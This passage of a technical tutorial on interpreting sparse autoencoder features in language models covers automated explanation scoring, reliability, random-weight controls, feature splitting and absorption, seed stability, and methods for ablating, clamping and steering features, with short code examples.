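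A feature counts as semantic here if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its token scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B had a semantic output side, with higher shares in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was near zero in early layers and rose to over 50% in the last one. The share of Llama features with coherent input tokens started high and became negligible after the first third of the model. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which may be why the input and output sides of its features look alike.

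The researchers set the cutoffs at the median for one chosen layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the percentages. They also tested the predictions on real text by removing 100 semantic features per layer. This changed the logit of the predicted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features that did not meet the standard.

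These SAEs decompose the residual stream. For MLP activations, the input side also needs the approximate multiplication by the up-projection described earlier, and in later layers the residual stream differs greatly from the embeddings. The output side needs only multiplication by W_down.

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

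### Automated interpretation

No one can read the dashboards of 100,000 features. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced a method for explaining neurons automatically. One language model writes an explanation from examples of the neuron's activity, and another tries to predict that activity from the explanation alone. Researchers now use versions of this method for SAE features.

In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B sees 40 texts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short explanation. They then test the explanation in several ways:

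- *Simulation*: the scoring model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- *Detection*: the scoring model sees whole texts and says which ones activate the feature.
- *Fuzzing*: each text has some tokens marked, and the scoring model says whether the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.

Writing explanations cost about $200 per million features at 2024 prices, and scoring them cost much more. The table gives the estimated costs for 100,000 features, with 100 texts per feature.

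| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At these prices, detection with Llama for a GPT-2 small dictionary of 24,576 features would cost about $145. The cheaper form of simulation requires the scoring model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of leading closed models did not offer.

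With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the median feature scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random explanations scored 0.51 on both. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of 81 explanations, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

The tests catch different mistakes. An explanation about verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It described the right tokens, mainly "is", but not the contexts in which the feature fires on them. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it didn't specify which part of the address activates the feature.

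An explanation can also score well on a balanced test but produce many false positives in ordinary data. Suppose the scoring model uses an explanation to predict that a feature fires on 90% of active texts and 10% of inactive ones, which gives 90% accuracy on a balanced test. If the feature fires in one text in 1,000, fewer than 1% of the texts the model picks out in ordinary data would activate it. When Bricken and colleagues instead weighted examples by their real frequency, almost all the weight fell on texts where the feature was inactive, so an explanation could score well if it led to predictions of zero nearly everywhere.

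### How repeatable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, on every test and in both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59%, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

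They measured reliability as the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features, where values below 0.5 count as poor:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Choice of examples | below 0 | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| Explaining model | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
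| Wording | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.24 to 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable method overall. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed, so it is risky to use alone, although it agreed with human ratings in 2024. Scores can legitimately differ between text collections if a feature is specific to one kind of text, but they were unreliable even between two collections of general web text.

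Average scores varied much less between draws of examples than the scores of individual features did. When features were scored by simulation or detection, the lists of the "ten most interpretable features" from two draws overlapped little or no more than they would by chance. Anyone choosing features by score should therefore repeat the whole procedure with several independent draws. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend caution about a ranking if its overlap between draws is less than twice what chance would give.

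### Trying to falsify an explanation

Randomly chosen inactive texts make tests of an explanation too easy. Suppose a feature fires on "the" in mathematical writing, but its explanation is "the word *the* in technical text". Random inactive texts are mostly not technical, so they rarely expose the error. Better inactive texts would include "the" in physics and chemistry writing. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found that automated explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemanticity, so they select inactive sentences that resemble active ones.

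Another test is to write new text that fits the explanation and check whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with the plausible label "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label failed to activate the feature, because it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written for a second feature's label, about web development, also produced no activation, because that feature responded to code in the Dart programming language.

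Newer systems repeat such tests automatically. *SAGE* (2025) keeps several explanations for each feature and revises them over multiple rounds. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that shouldn't, then uses the failures to improve its hypotheses. *From Input to Output* (2026) adds interventions, so the agent also tests how the feature affects the model's output.

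Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe features without collecting examples. They insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tune the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained system also works on features it wasn't trained on and on other SAEs. Its descriptions still need the same tests as any others.

Trying to falsify a label matters most when the label is ambitious, such as "reasoning". A feature that fires on step-by-step solutions may seem to track reasoning when it only tracks phrases common in such text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that sparsity biases features toward such simple, stable cues and away from the more varied activity that accompanies them. They insert suspected cue tokens into other text and use a language model to search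 for counterexamples. If a few inserted words activate the feature, the "reasoning" label is wrong.

### Controls with random weights

A feature can pass many of these tests without reflecting anything the model learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the same values. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's MLP activations and interpreted the SAE's features in the usual way.

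The features from the shuffled model had a higher median score for automated interpretation than those from the real one. Many fired only on a single token, such as "span" or "file", even at their weakest activations, which made them easy to explain and predict. They exist because a token's embedding remains recognisable after passing through random weights, so an SAE can find the token even if the model has learned nothing about it.

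Other measures did distinguish the two models. Among features not limited to one token, the real model's scored higher, while the shuffled model's scored about as poorly as polysemantic neurons. Human raters also scored the real model's features higher. In the test of favoured output tokens, the shuffled model's features scored 50%, the same as guessing.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a larger version of this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of several random versions. Some had new random weights of the same average size, with or without the original embeddings, and one was the model before training. They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced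 every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token occurred.

In Pythia-6.9B, fuzzing scores for the trained and random models overlapped across layers, while those for the noise control were near chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues write that the 2023 scores effectively distinguished random from trained one-layer transformers, but the medians Bricken and colleagues report for automated interpretation are evidence against this.

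The trained models did have more complex features. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. H is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and ln 8, or about 2.1, for one that divides its activation equally among eight. In the trained models, the average rose in later layers. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. A high H isn't proof of an abstract concept, since the noise control had the highest values, but together with a good explanation score it rules out the trivial single-token case.

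Other controls keep the model and randomise the SAE. Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.55 from a randomly initialised TopK SAE, far below the 0.76 of trained ones. The stronger random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

| Compare the score with | What a clear gap rules out |
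|---|---|
| Random explanations for the same features | The scoring model could do as well without the explanation |
| An SAE with random parts on the same model | Training the SAE made no difference |
| An SAE trained on a model with shuffled weights | The features reflect only the text and the architecture |
| Single-token features, scored separately | Easy features account for the average |

For the MLP activations of GPT-2 small, the shuffled-weight control requires one extra SAE with the same width, L0 and training text. A sample of features from each SAE is enough for the comparison. In Paulo and colleagues' results, the middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 100 features from each SAE, the difference between the two average scores then has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of less than 0.04 could easily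 be chance.

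## Features that split, absorb one another or change between runs

An SAE trained with a different width, sparsity level or random seed may divide the same activations into different features. So even a feature with a well-tested, accurate label may not be a natural unit of the model.

### Splitting

A single feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In the one-layer model's smallest dictionary, with 512 features, one feature fired on all tokens of base64 strings. With 4,096 features, Bricken and colleagues found three features that together covered the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ASCII text. The third feature's pattern wasn't obvious until the researchers decoded the strings. An early clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes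 to six spaces. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

These splits match differences in what the model predicts. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token in base64 is almost never followed by another. The digit feature therefore has much lower logit weights for digits than the letter feature does. The 512-feature dictionary also has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which favours words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the 16,384-feature dictionary, one of its narrower versions fires in text about machine learning and favours "dataset" and "classifier".

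Wider dictionaries can also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one has to be active at a time, so an SAE with enough room can lower its L0 by learning "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small's residual stream. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four for each direction. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so many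 of the decompositions are rough.

Researchers can test for splitting by training SAEs of two widths on the same activations and matching each feature in the wider SAE to the most similar feature in the narrower one. Leask and colleagues used a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the threshold in GPT-2 small. Adding a feature below that threshold to the narrower SAE usually reduced the reconstruction error, which suggests that the narrower SAE lacked the information. Adding one above the threshold usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. One feature below the threshold was for "make sure". It appeared in an SAE with 1,536 features, and its closest match in the 768-feature SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3, so the narrower SAE lacked the concept and the feature was not the result of a split.

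Splitting is often harmless if the researcher notices it. Someone who wants to detect base64 can add up the activations of the three features, while someone studying how the model treats digits can keep the features separate.

### Absorption

A more troublesome fault is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing in cases that a narrower feature covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 seemed to track tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short", fired instead.

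The researchers compared both features with a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to identify the first letter from the activations. Feature 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Setting it to zero had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from its direction, so feature 1085 represented both the word and its first letter.

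A two-dimensional example shows why sparsity favours this arrangement. Let the feature "starts with S" be the direction (1, 0) and the feature "short" be (0, 1), so the token "short" has the vector (1, 1).

| | Directions | Activations on "short" | Sum | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Absorption | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

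Both dictionaries reconstruct "short" perfectly, and both represent other S-words with the first feature alone. Absorption lowers both an L1 penalty and a penalty on the number of active features. In a TopK SAE, it frees a place for another feature. The encoder can implement absorption with the row (1, −1), which gives the first feature an activation of 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short".

Absorption works because "short" always starts with S. If the second concept could occur alone, as the vector (0, 1), the absorbing feature would wrongly add the first concept to the reconstruction. In an artificial test with four known directions, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only with another.

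Top examples can't reveal absorption, because they show only where a feature fires. The test is to look for false negatives:

1. Train a probe for the concept on labelled examples.
2. Find the feature, or the few split features, that best match the concept.
3. Collect tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fire.
4. Set the other active features to zero one at a time, and check whether one of them carries the concept.

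Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, and the rate rose with width and sparsity. Their measure probably understates absorption because it counts only cases where the main features are completely inactive. Karvonen and colleagues often saw partial absorption, in which the main feature fires weakly and other features make up the difference.

There is much less evidence about absorption in MLP layers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, but they warn that the existing measure may not suit MLP layers. The Arabic-script feature discussed earlier is consistent with absorption, since it doesn't fire on "al-" while another Arabic feature does. Confirming absorption would require showing that the "al-" feature also includes the general Arabic direction.

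Anyone using a feature as a detector should therefore measure its sensitivity on labelled text. If the feature misses too many examples, they can add the absorbing features to the detector or use the probe instead.

### Hedging

Absorption gets worse with width, but an SAE with too few features tends to merge correlated concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this *hedging* in *Feature Hedging*. It comes from the reconstruction error rather than the pressure for sparsity.

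The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example where L0 was too low and tilting concept A's direction towards concept B lowered the total error. Here, the SAE has no room for a B feature. If B occurs only with A, a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the tilt, because the tilted feature fires on the same tokens as an untilted one would. If B tends to be absent when A is present, the feature picks up a negative amount of B instead.

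To measure hedging, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new features on the same text. If the old features had been hedging, their directions should lose the parts that the new features now represent. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 or less but still present at 65,536.

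In one case, a single feature added to an SAE with 8,192 features learned to fire on CSS files linked from HTML pages. The existing feature that changed most along the new feature's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links, and had apparently contained some of the CSS concept.

A wider SAE reduces hedging but increases the risk of absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, since their small inner dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging. If the test shows that a feature is hedging, it is worth finding its closest match in a wider dictionary before interpreting small components of its direction.

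### Concepts that fill a curve or surface

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction at any autoencoder width. Bhalla and colleagues found that in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop and colours lie on a curved surface that reflects hue and lightness. They call such a shape a *concept manifold*. Moving the activations gradually from one day or colour to another changed the model's output smoothly, so the output depends on the shape.

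If a concept fills a circle of radius 1, an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point, because feature activations can't be negative. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of compact solution *capture*.

The SAE can also cover the circle with many features that each handle one short arc, which they call *tiling*. If N features point in evenly spaced directions and only the nearest one is active, the largest squared error is

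sin²(π/N)

The error is about 0.19 for 7 features and 0.01 for 30. Each extra feature reduces it, so the concept can keep splitting as the dictionary grows, without reaching a natural set of parts. The starting point is also arbitrary, because rotating all the directions by the same angle gives a different dictionary that works equally well. Two training runs can therefore divide the same circle differently.

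The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama fell between these cases. Even SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance spread each manifold over many more features than it had dimensions, and these features partly overlapped. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A label based on the top examples of one such feature would miss the larger structure.

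The practical response is to treat a group of features as the unit. Similar decoder directions are a poor guide to these groups, because features that cover different parts of a manifold can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features fire together or exclude one another. With s_i = 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is inactive, they fitted the model

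p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The numbers h_i adjust for how often each feature fires, and J_ij measures the direct link between two features after accounting for the other features. If J_ij is positive, the two features tend to fire together, as in capture; if it is negative, they tend to exclude each other, as features for Monday and Tuesday might. Either pattern can indicate that the features belong to the same manifold.

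This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers still call it a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct. A simpler first step is to plot the activations for an ordered set of inputs, such as the years from 1900 to 2000, and see whether neighbouring features activate one after another.

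### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same MLP outputs in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both matched the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the others.

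Some of these unmatched features had convincing labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 on detection. The other SAE had no close equivalent, so a high detection score doesn't show that another SAE will learn the same feature.

Other researchers report very different levels of stability. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) argue that the pessimism about stability is premature, and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. Borobia and colleagues found matches for fewer than 4% of features.

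| Source | Vector | Features | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | MLP output, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Residual stream, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion | 75% average reappearance |
| Song and colleagues | Residual stream, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 500 million | Average similarity of 0.80 |
| Borobia and colleagues | Residual stream, three models | 8 per dimension | 1.5 million | 1% to 4% matched |

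These figures measure different things, so an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features reappear. The number of features counted as matching also depends on the threshold. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. That is loose for two supposedly identical directions, but the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. In Song and colleagues' main comparison, about 92% of pairs had a similarity above 0.34, and 83% were above 0.58. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold reduced the share of stable features for every type of SAE but didn't change how the types ranked.

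The matching procedure seems to matter less. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results whether they required one-to-one pairs or let several features share a best match, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Borobia and colleagues' low figure is more likely due to their tiny training set, since other studies found that stability increased with training. But even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of Gerasimov and colleagues' features reappeared in at most 5% of runs.

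In Paulo and Belrose's tests, features overlapped less between runs when the SAE was wider or k was higher. Gerasimov and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs with about 60 active features per token. In the ReLU SAE, 81% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% in the TopK SAE, but the ReLU SAE explained less variance (83% against 89%). Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent than ReLU. Their ReLU SAE had many very rare features, which lowered its average. Rare features were also less consistent in their TopK SAE, where the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

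Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for their lower frequency. The unstable features were not just noise, because as a group they occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. This suggests that each run learned different directions within that subspace. On artificial data with directions crowded into a two-dimensional plane, the SAEs also found the plane but divided it differently in each run.

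Checking stability requires at least one more SAE with a different seed. If `W_1` and `W_2` hold the decoder directions of the two SAEs as rows of length 1, this code gives the share of features that return at several thresholds:

```python
best = (W_1 @ W_2.T).max(dim=1).values
for t in (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9):
    print(t, (best >= t).float().mean().item())
```

For two dictionaries of 24,576 features, the similarity matrix takes up about 2.4 GB at 32 bits per number, so it may have to be computed in blocks. More seeds give a better estimate of how often an individual feature returns, but even with four extra runs, a feature that returns only half the time has a 6% chance of appearing in all four.

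If an important feature doesn't reappear in another run, its neighbours may cover the same subspace, so the group is a better unit of analysis than the single feature. Another option is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialised a new SAE with the features that had reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its features were more stable.

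Seed tests also complement the earlier control with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable across seeds.

### Comparing two models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with different random seeds, then trained an SAE on each. The neurons of one model don't correspond to those of the other, so comparing decoder directions would be meaningless. Instead, the researchers ran both models on the same text and correlated the feature activations. They matched each feature in the first SAE with the most similar feature in the second. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

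This result suggests that many features reflect something both models learned from the text. It's compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, because the measures and the SAEs were different. The 2023 SAEs had only 4,096 features and used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and both choices were associated with higher overlap in Paulo and Belrose's tests. Half the features had a weaker match than the median of 0.72, and some of these may represent concepts that the two SAEs split differently.

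Features that fire on the same tokens can have different logit weights. The Arabic-script features in the two models had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features raised the probability of Arabic tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens looked like noise. Bricken and colleagues then multiplied each activation by the logit weight of the token that came next, and the similarity between features on this measure agreed much better with their activation similarity. This measure is therefore more useful than logit weights alone for checking whether two features have the same function.

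### Whether a correct dictionary exists

Leask and colleagues argue that no single width gives a dictionary that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Widening the SAE adds concepts that narrower dictionaries miss, but it also produces more features that break down into simpler ones, such as the one for Einstein.

Song and colleagues reply that a unique dictionary can exist in principle. Suppose every vector is an exact combination of at most k directions, and no two different combinations of that size produce the same vector. With enough varied examples, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reconstruct the data perfectly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions. In a small test on artificial data, a TopK SAE with the right width and k recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97.

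Real SAEs don't meet these conditions, because they leave reconstruction error and nobody knows the right width or k. Even on artificial data, consistency fell when the width was wrong. With 80 true directions and 160 features, the SAEs matched the true directions at 0.95 but each other at only 0.77, because different runs used the spare features differently. With 800 true directions and 80 features, the match between runs fell to 0.60. The theorem shows that disagreement between runs isn't inevitable, but not that a language model has one correct dictionary.

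Bricken and colleagues were more optimistic than Leask and colleagues about an ideal set of features, and conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would find it. But they also thought the exact number of features might matter less than it seems, because a narrow dictionary can serve as a "summary" of a wider one. Leask and colleagues reached a similar practical conclusion for different reasons, and recommended that researchers try several widths and choose one for the task. For example, the 512-feature dictionary is enough to find out whether the one-layer model recognises base64, but explaining why the model rarely predicts one digit token after another requires the 4,096-feature dictionary.

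## Changing a feature and measuring the effect

Example texts show when a feature fires, and logit weights estimate which tokens it makes more likely. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers change its activation, run the rest of the model and measure how the output changes.

### Four ways to edit a feature

Each edit adds a multiple of the feature's direction d_i to the activation vector x.

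| Edit | New activation vector | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x − f_i d_i | Does the output depend on this feature? |
| Clamping | x + (c − f_i) d_i | What happens when the feature's activation is c? |
| Steering | x + a d_i | What happens when the feature is stronger by a? |
| Patching | x + (f_i′ − f_i) d_i | Does this feature carry the difference between two prompts? |

The researcher chooses c and a. Ablation is clamping with c = 0. In patching, f_i′ is the feature's activation at the matching position in another prompt. Many papers use "steering" for any edit intended to change the model's generated text.

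Suppose x = (2.0, 2.5), d_i = (0.6, 0.8) and f_i = 3. Ablation subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (0.2, 0.1). Clamping the feature at 5 gives (3.2, 4.1), as does steering by adding 2d_i. But on a token where the feature is inactive, clamping at 5 adds 5d_i, while steering still adds 2d_i. Steering therefore preserves the differences in the feature's activation between tokens, which clamping removes.

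If the encoder had given f_i = 4 for the same x, ablation would leave (−0.4, −0.7). Negative activations are normal in gated MLPs, but a ReLU layer can never produce them, and these values are also too low for the GELU in GPT-2 small. This can happen when the encoder overestimates a feature, or when other active features have negative entries that were partly cancelling it. The MLP output still changes by exactly −f_i W_down d_i, but the layer might never produce the resulting output by itself, so it's worth counting how many neurons an edit pushes out of range. Resetting those neurons to zero brings them back into range, but the total change is then no longer a multiple of d_i.

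The formulas assume directions of length 1, but some SAEs, such as those of Templeton and colleagues, let the lengths vary. If a direction has length 2 and nobody corrects for it, clamping f_i at 5 has twice the intended effect. Similarly, if an SAE was trained on activations multiplied by 5, the edit must be divided by 5 before it is applied to raw activations.

Editing several features means computing all their activations from the original x and adding up the changes. Running the encoder again after each edit would give a different result, because changing one feature alters the encoder values of others with overlapping directions.

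### Keeping the reconstruction error

All four formulas edit the real activation vector, x = x̂ + e, so the reconstruction error e stays in place. The alternative is to change f_i inside the SAE and pass the decoder's output to the model. For ablation, the model then receives

x̂ − f_i d_i = x − f_i d_i − e

This removes both the feature and the error, so the measured effect includes everything the SAE failed to reproduce.

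In the earlier example, the loss was 3.50 for the intact model and 3.71 with the SAE's reconstruction. Suppose that ablating one feature in the real activations raises the loss to 3.51. Passing the SAE's edited output to the later layers instead might give 3.72. Compared with the intact model, the ablation would then appear to add 0.22 to the loss instead of 0.01. Comparing 3.72 with 3.71 removes most of this distortion, but the later layers still receive a degraded vector and may respond differently to the feature.

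This code clamps one feature in layer 6 of GPT-2 small and keeps the error:

```python
def clamp(x, hook):
    f_i = encode(x)[..., i]
    change = (c - f_i)[..., None] * d_i
    change[:, 0] = 0
    return x + change

with torch.no_grad():
    logits = model.run_with_hooks(
        tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.mlp.hook_post", clamp)])
```

Here `encode` returns the feature activations. The third line of the function leaves the first position unchanged, as in the measurement of loss recovered.

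### Planning and running the experiment

1. Choose the prompts and the outcome measure before looking at any results.
2. Choose the token positions to edit.
3. Run the model with and without the edit.
4. Repeat the edit at several strengths.
5. Apply the same edit to unrelated text and record the side effects.

Pairs of prompts that differ in one property make the results easier to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measures ln P(are) − ln P(is). This difference can reveal effects too small to change the model's top choice. If an edit changes the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.50 and 0.30, accuracy stays the same, but the difference falls from 1.10 to 0.51.

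A measure based on one pair of words can be misleading. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that "is" and "are" also introduce the present progressive, and "has" and "have" the perfect, so a feature related to tense could look like one for grammatical number. They instead combine ln(P(singular)/P(plural)) over 367 verb pairs. Rare verbs are noisy. After "The dogs that the cat sees", for example, Pythia-70M gives the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. The measure therefore gives each pair the weight

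−1 / ln(P(singular) + P(plural))

This is 0.43 for a pair with a total probability of 0.1 and 0.11 for a pair with a total probability of 0.0001. The score also falls if the edit changes the total probability of a verb pair or of all non-verbs, so edits that disrupt the model in other ways score lower.

An effect's size is easier to interpret when compared with the largest effect possible at that site. Makelov and colleagues measure that maximum by replacing the whole activation vector with the one from the other prompt. If this changes the outcome by 2.0 and patching one feature changes it by 0.5, patching the feature produces a quarter of the possible effect.

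Which positions to edit depends on the model. In the one-layer model, nothing moves information between positions after the MLP layer, so an edit at one token affects only the prediction of the next one. In GPT-2 small, attention can carry the effect of an edit in layer 6 to any later token, so editing the subject noun tests whether the feature supplies information that the model uses at later tokens. Editing the last token tests the feature's effect on the next prediction.

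A sensible sweep of clamped values runs from zero to somewhat above the feature's maximum on ordinary text. Later layers normalise their input, so a very large edit leaves little of the original signal. If the residual stream vector has length 50 and the edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the added vector accounts for 1% of the squared length of the result. At length 50 it accounts for half, and at length 500 for 99%, so the output hardly depends on the prompt. A gradual change in the output within the feature's normal range is better evidence about its ordinary role than a dramatic change at ten times its maximum.

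Mean ablation can be better than setting a feature to zero when the feature is active on most tokens, because zero may not be a neutral value for it. Marks and colleagues replaced features with their average at each position when studying verb agreement, but set them to zero when editing a classifier.

Ablating a feature does nothing at positions where it is inactive, so side effects are most likely in other kinds of text that activate it. Clamping it to a value above zero can affect every token. The average KL divergence between the edited and unedited models on ordinary text measures the overall damage, and scores on unrelated tasks can show which abilities got worse.

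### Ranking thousands of features with gradients

Testing every feature separately is slow. With an L0 of 100, a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 feature activations in each layer, and ablating them one at a time would take 2,000 runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the outcome measure m with respect to x:

change in m ≈ (f_i′ − f_i)(∇m · d_i)

Ablating feature i changes its activation from f_i to f_i′ = 0. Suppose f_i = 3, the feature's decoder direction is d_i = (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the output metric with respect to the MLP activations is (0.5, 0.25). The dot product of d_i and the gradient is 0.5, so the estimated effect of ablation is (0 − 3) × 0.5 = −1.5. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every layer and position. Patching needs another forward pass, on the second prompt, to get f_i′.

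A common coding mistake makes every feature's gradient zero. If the program computes the error as x − x̂ and adds it back to x̂, the feature activations cancel out. The program must treat the error as a constant during the backward pass, or use the formula above, which needs only the gradient with respect to x.

The estimate assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the feature. Suppose the outcome is m = min(f, 2), so it stops rising once the feature reaches 2. At f = 3 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of ablation is also zero, although the real effect is −2. *Integrated gradients* reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the old and new values. With ten points at 0, 0.3, 0.6, ..., 2.7, the gradient is 1 at seven of them and 0 at three, which gives an estimate of −3 × 0.7 = −2.1.

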